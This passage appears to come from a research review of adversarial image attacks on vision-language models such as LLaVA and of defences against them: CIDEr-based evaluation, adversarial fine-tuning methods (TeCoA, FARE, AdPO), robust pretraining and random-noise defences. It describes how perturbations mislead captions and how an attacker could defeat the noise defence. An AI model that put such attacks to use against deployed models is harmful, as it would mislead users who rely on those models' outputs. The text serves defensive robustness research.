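The ensemble uses CIDEr to decide which images to keep attacking, so CIDEr's errors affect the search as well as the result. A correct caption in unusual words can score below 10, and the procedure then treats the image as broken. Such a caption has several chances to appear, because the ensemble makes up to six attempts per image. A caption that would mislead a user may also score well above the threshold and make the model look partly robust. For example, "a dog stands in a field" shares many phrases with the human captions for a picture of a cow.

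An average score also doesn't show how the damage is spread across images. FARE's COCO score of 21.7 at 4/255 could mean that the model described about three images in ten as well as before and the rest completely wrongly, or that every caption lost some detail. The first case is far worse for a user, who can't tell which captions to trust. Publishing the distribution of scores over the images would distinguish the two.

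When a language model judges the captions, the scores may depend heavily on the reference text. Li and colleagues used the victim model's description of the clean image as the reference on ImageNet, and human captions on Flickr30k. Their attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 99.2% on ImageNet to 54.5% on Flickr30k, while the rate for CoA, a much weaker attack, rose from 5.1% to 15.7%.

The gap between a strong attack and a weak one shrank from 94 percentage points to 39. Human captions could have narrowed it in two ways. A model's normal description matches them less closely than it would match another description by the same model, which makes the weak attack appear more damaging. Having five captions also gives a wrong description more chances to match one, which makes the strong attack appear less damaging. But the images also differ between the datasets, so the effect of the references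 isn't certain. Scoring the same attacked images against both kinds of reference would measure it directly.

### Which tests recent evaluations use

Malik and colleagues' 2026 study follows the ensemble procedure closely, using 500 images from each of six captioning and question-answering datasets. Its main results all come from attacks on the likelihood. It uses the two Carlini-Wagner attacks only in a side comparison on one defended model, and readers can't tell from the name how these attacks combine the margins of several words.

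Li and colleagues had no gradients from the closed models they attacked, so their loss used image features. Two 2025 studies did have access to whole models. QAVA compared its feature loss with one based on the likelihood of answers, and VEAttack made the same comparison using captions. None of these four evaluations includes a summed margin over generated words in its main tests. The ensemble of Schlarmann and colleagues could easily add one as a further attack on the images that survive, though this would take some extra runtime.

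Defences that use randomness require a different change to the test. Malik and colleagues added random noise to each image before undefended LLaVA processed it. An attack computed without that noise may fail only because the noise disturbs a finely tuned perturbation, so they averaged the attacker's loss over several noisy copies of the image, with noise from the same range as the defence. Even then, the noise raised the model's scores from near zero to about the level of robust models. But their attacker didn't know the exact noise the defence would add, and they warn that the result doesn't extend to attackers who know the defence fully and adapt to it.

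## Training models against likelihood attacks

A developer who wants a model to do well in these tests can run the attack during training. This is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues formulated for classifiers as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\delta$ for the change to the image. Each training step has two parts:

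1. Keep the weights fixed and run a few iterations of PGD on each image to raise the loss $L$.
2. Keep the attacked images fixed and update the weights to lower the loss on them.

The inner maximisation is an untargeted attack, so the developer has to choose $L$ just as an attacker does. Each PGD iteration needs its own forward and backward pass through the model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) say in *Double Visual Defense* that these passes often add five to ten times more compute. The training attacks described here therefore run for only two to ten iterations, compared with 100 or more in a test.

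### Protecting labels, features or answers

TeCoA, a method by Mao and colleagues, uses class labels. It fine-tunes CLIP's vision encoder $\phi$ on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. With $\psi(t_k)$ as the text embedding for class $k$, the loss for an attacked image $z$ with label $y$ is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

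This is the likelihood loss for a single word, with the class names as the vocabulary. It protects only the choice among those names. If a photograph is labeled "dog", the loss doesn't penalize the encoder for losing the writing on a sign behind the dog.

Schlarmann and colleagues also point out that cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so training could triple the length of an image's features without changing the loss. LLaVA and similar models use the features without rescaling them, so their language models would then receive input unlike any they were trained on.

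Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE, needs no labels. It keeps the features of every attacked image close to those that the original encoder $\phi_{\text{org}}$ gave the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The inner attack here is a feature-distance attack. The clean image is one of the allowed values of $z$, so a low loss also keeps the clean features near their old values. A developer can then put the new encoder into an existing LLaVA without retraining anything else. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most $2/\lVert\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\rVert_2$ times the distance the features have moved. If the original features have length 10 and move by 0.5, the similarity changes by at most 0.1.

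The remaining option is to attack and train on $L_{\text{seq}}$, the summed likelihood loss of the reference answer. This protects the answers themselves, and training can change the language model as well as the encoder. In the earlier example of an invented encoder with two features, the language model used only one. FARE would keep both features steady, while the likelihood loss would not constrain the unused one. But another question might depend on that feature, and the training data may not include such a question. The likelihood loss also takes a lot of compute, since every PGD iteration has to run through the language model.

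The table compares the two encoder methods in LLaVA. Both training and the attacked scores use a budget of 4/255.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 9.3 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 10.9 |

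TeCoA lost 44% of the clean score on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, while FARE lost 26%. This is consistent with class labels leaving such details unprotected. Under attack the two were much closer, with TeCoA slightly ahead on VQAv2. Training FARE with a smaller perturbation budget of 2/255 raised its clean COCO score to 109.9 but lowered its attacked score to 31.0. Fine-tuning took only two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

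### AdPO: a preference for the clean description

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *AdPO*, borrowed a method that developers use to make chatbots favour the answers people prefer. They attack each image $x$ by feature distance to get $x'$, then have the model describe both. Call the description of the clean image $y_c$ and that of the attacked image $y_a$. The preference loss is

$$L_P = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_a \mid x')}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_a \mid x')}\right)$$

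where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss falls when the clean description becomes more likely on the clean image, or the misleading one less likely on the attacked image.

Like an untargeted attack, the second part specifies no replacement. A model could stop writing "a dog" for an attacked cow and write "a horse" instead. Liu and colleagues report that $L_P$ preserves clean performance but adds little robustness. They suspect that the model learns which wording to prefer and ignores the image. Their remedy is to add the likelihood loss for the correct description on the attacked image:

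$$L_{\text{AdPO}} = L_P - \lambda\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x')$$

The paper contradicts itself about $\lambda$. Raising it improves robustness according to the description of the method, but clean performance according to the discussion of the experiments. The first claim fits the formula better, since $\lambda$ multiplies the only term that rewards a correct description of the attacked image.

AdPO changes only the encoder. To save compute, Liu and colleagues trained it with a language model of 450 million parameters, then moved it into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. With the encoder trained at a perturbation budget of 4/255, LLaVA scored 109.2 on clean COCO images and 47.8 under attack at 4/255, well above FARE on both. On VQAv2 it scored 70.0 and 32.4, which were smaller gains over FARE, and on TextVQA its attacked score of 10.1 was below FARE's. Nearly all the scores they give for CLIP, TeCoA and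 FARE match Schlarmann and colleagues' to the last digit, so they probably took them from that paper. If the two groups drew different random images, that could account for the smaller differences between AdPO and FARE.

On OpenFlamingo, the encoder trained at 2/255 beat the one trained at 4/255 in all eight attacked scores, including those at 4/255, although the paper describes the 4/255 encoder as more robust. On LLaVA, the larger training budget mostly helped, as expected. Either the benefit of a larger budget doesn't carry over reliably to a different language model, or the results contain a mistake.

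### Robust pretraining at scale

TeCoA, FARE and AdPO all fine-tune ordinary CLIP on ImageNet. Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP's original features limits how robust an encoder can become. They instead used encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained on web-scale sets of images and captions. The inner attack in this pretraining alters images to make them match the wrong captions. It is similar to TeCoA's attack but uses a vast range of captions instead of 1,000 class names.

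These encoders have their own feature space, so LLaVA has to be trained to work with them. Malik and colleagues used LLaVA's usual two stages. The first trains the projection layer on image-text pairs, and the second trains the projection layer and the language model to follow instructions. Their main encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, has the same architecture as the CLIP encoder it replaces. The table gives averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets. The attacked scores are for the attack ensemble at 8/255. "End-to-end" means adversarial training on the likelihood loss in the second stage.

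| Encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, end-to-end | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| Ordinary CLIP, end-to-end | 54.8 | 0.8 | 36.5 | 0.3 |

Replacing FARE with the pretrained encoder added 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points of accuracy under attack, and also raised clean scores. LLaVA's lack of adaptation to FARE doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Malik and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA's entire language model to work with FARE, it still scored only 18.0 on COCO under the same attack, compared with 47.1 with AdvXL-G, a larger pretrained encoder.

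They conclude that captions matter more than scale in pretraining. The evidence for this is weaker, because their example of an encoder trained without captions is a smaller network trained only on ImageNet, so it also differs in size and amount of data. Separating these factors would require an encoder trained adversarially on a web-scale set of images without text.

Another of their comparisons is more informative about the choice of loss. AdvXLCLIP-H had only the image-caption pretraining, while AdvXL-H had further adversarial training on ImageNet classes. The further training lowered the average caption score from 100.0 to 82.9 on clean images and from 44.2 to 32.9 under attack. Clean accuracy on TextVQA fell from 42.3 to 21.0. Training with the class loss seems to make even an already robust encoder discard useful detail.

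All these robust encoders are more sensitive than ordinary CLIP to common image defects, and the clean scores don't show this. Malik and colleagues measured how much the COCO score fell between the mildest and the most severe version of each defect. With fog, it fell by 14% for ordinary CLIP, 84% for FARE and 61% for AdvXLCLIP-L. With reduced contrast, it fell by 31%, 94% and 95% respectively. They stress that the pretrained encoders beat the other robust ones, which is true for fog, but a user with a badly lit photograph might be better off with ordinary CLIP.

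### End-to-end training on the likelihood loss

In the end-to-end runs, Malik and colleagues used three PGD iterations at 4/255 to raise the likelihood loss of each reference answer, then trained the model to lower it. They kept the encoder frozen and updated only the projection and the language model. Starting from AdvXLCLIP-L, this training raised CIDEr by 1.9 points and accuracy by 4.3 percentage points under the strong attack, but lowered them by 4.0 points and 2.4 percentage points on clean images.

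Chance could explain some of the small gain in captions, since each score comes from 500 images. Under a single attack at 4/255, captions went from 81.5 to 81.2 and accuracy stayed at 43.0. Training with five PGD iterations instead of three didn't help either, with attacked averages of 42.7 and 29.8. Solving the inner problem better therefore doesn't always produce a more robust model.

In early 2025, Wang and colleagues tried end-to-end training with a larger encoder that they had pretrained adversarially on billions of images. The attacked scores in this table are for 8/255.

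| Likelihood training | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 41.1 |
| Three iterations, 4/255 | 116.6 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 43.9 |
| Five iterations, 8/255 | 108.6 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 52.4 |

Training with the same attack that Malik and colleagues used also gave modest gains. The larger budget improved scores on questions far more, but lowered scores on clean captions by over ten points. This suggests that likelihood training may be able to add more than Malik and colleagues' 4.3 points.

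Wang and colleagues also noticed that a targeted attack can make a poor model look robust. At 16/255, targeted attacks succeeded on 65.0% of attempts with FARE and 26.7% with TeCoA, although TeCoA gives worse captions. They suspect that TeCoA makes LLaVA more likely to write text unrelated to the image. Such text is hard to steer by changing the image, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of robustness unless the model also scores well on clean images.

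### Why training from ordinary CLIP fails

When the same training started from ordinary CLIP, it nearly halved the clean caption score. Under a single attack at 8/255, it also lowered the caption score from 5.1 to 1.8 and accuracy from 12.5% to 5.9%. Malik and colleagues argue that CLIP's features are too fragile, so adversarial training disrupts the connection between image and language instead of strengthening it. They call robust features a prerequisite for this training.

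The frozen encoder may explain more specifically why captions of clean images got worse. Suppose an attack can give a picture of a cow nearly the same features as a picture of a horse. The language model then has to write "cow" for those features in one training example and "horse" in another, and no change to its weights can satisfy both. It can lower its average loss by relying less on the image and writing whatever is generally likely, which would also hurt its captions of clean images. A robust encoder keeps the two sets of features distinct, so the language model can learn which caption goes with which.

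If that is right, the encoder doesn't need to be robust at the start, as long as training can change it. The evidence on this is mixed. Wang and colleagues report that training from ordinary CLIP produced a "completely crashed model", even though their recipe updates the encoder. But it does so at a twentieth of the normal learning rate, perhaps too slowly to repair the features before the language model deteriorates. With AdPO, a robust encoder wasn't needed at the start. It begins with ordinary CLIP, uses the likelihood loss on attacked images, and works. It freezes the language model instead of the encoder, and also trains on clean images.

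So Malik and colleagues' results support the narrower claim that training the language model can't make up for a fragile, frozen encoder. A direct test would unfreeze the encoder and repeat their failed run at several learning rates, with and without clean images in each batch.

Unfreezing an already robust encoder can make the model less robust. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the average caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang and colleagues updated their encoder and still saw gains, possibly because they used a low learning rate, but they do not report results with the encoder frozen.

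### Random noise at test time

Besides retraining, Malik and colleagues tried adding random noise to images for undefended LLaVA. This raised its scores on attacked images to about the level of robust models and lowered its scores on clean images only slightly. They explain that noise barely moves the features of a clean image but moves those of an attacked image much further, mostly back towards the clean ones. As the noise increased, the cosine similarity between attacked and clean features rose from 0.53 without noise to 0.71. Their end-to-end trained model had little feature damage to repair. They think the attack pushes features into an unstable region outside the range of ordinary images. Another possible explanation is that the perturbation depends on exact pixel values, which noise of a similar size disturbs. At 0.71 the features have only partly recovered, so the language model must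 tolerate a fair amount of remaining error.

Malik and colleagues take this as evidence that the harm passes mainly through the vision encoder. In one sense it must, because the language model receives the image only through the encoder. The low similarity without noise is better evidence, because it means the attack greatly changes the features.

Malik and colleagues' transfer tests support the same conclusion. They attacked LLaVA with one encoder and gave the images to versions with other encoders but the same type of language model. Images made at 8/255 on ordinary CLIP reduced the CLIP version's COCO score to 1.95, but the FARE version still scored 114.1, close to its clean score of 117.9. Sharing a language model therefore isn't enough for an attack to transfer. The language model may still contribute, though, because robust encoders should resist images that weren't made for them. Each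 language model had also been fine-tuned with its own encoder, so the language models were no longer identical.

Versions of LLaVA with two encoders provide stronger evidence. With AdvXL-G alone, the COCO score under a single attack at 8/255 was 75.6. Adding ordinary CLIP reduced it to 10.9, nearly as low as the 8.4 with CLIP alone. The language model still had access to AdvXL-G's robust features, but CLIP's corrupted ones were enough to ruin the caption. Training the language model helps somewhat, as the 4.3-point gain with a frozen encoder shows.

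### An attacker who knows about the noise

The noise defence depends on what the attacker doesn't know. Malik and colleagues call their setting black-box, but the attacker has the model's weights and gradients and lacks only the operations that the user applies to the image. An attacker who knows that the user adds noise $r$ would maximise the average loss over it:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[L_{\text{seq}}(x+\delta+r)\right]$$

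Averaging the gradient over several noisy copies of an image favours perturbations that work under most noise rather than ones that depend on exact pixel values. Malik and colleagues' test already did this, and the noise still helped. But the strength of such an attack depends on how many copies it uses, because random error in the averaged gradient shrinks only with the square root of that number. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

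If the attacker knew the exact noise, for example because the software always used the same random seed, the defence would be a fixed change to the image. The attacker could add that noise before computing the gradient and then attack as usual. An undefended encoder should be about as fragile around the noisy image as around the clean one, so the defence would probably lose most of its benefit.

Fresh, secret noise is harder to defeat because one perturbation has to work for many possible draws. It may provide some robustness, though Malik and colleagues' warning about fully adaptive attackers still applies. Equating the performance of noise with that of a robust encoder therefore favors noise, because the attacks on the robust encoders already used full knowledge of the model. A fairer test would increase the number of copies and iterations until the score stopped falling.
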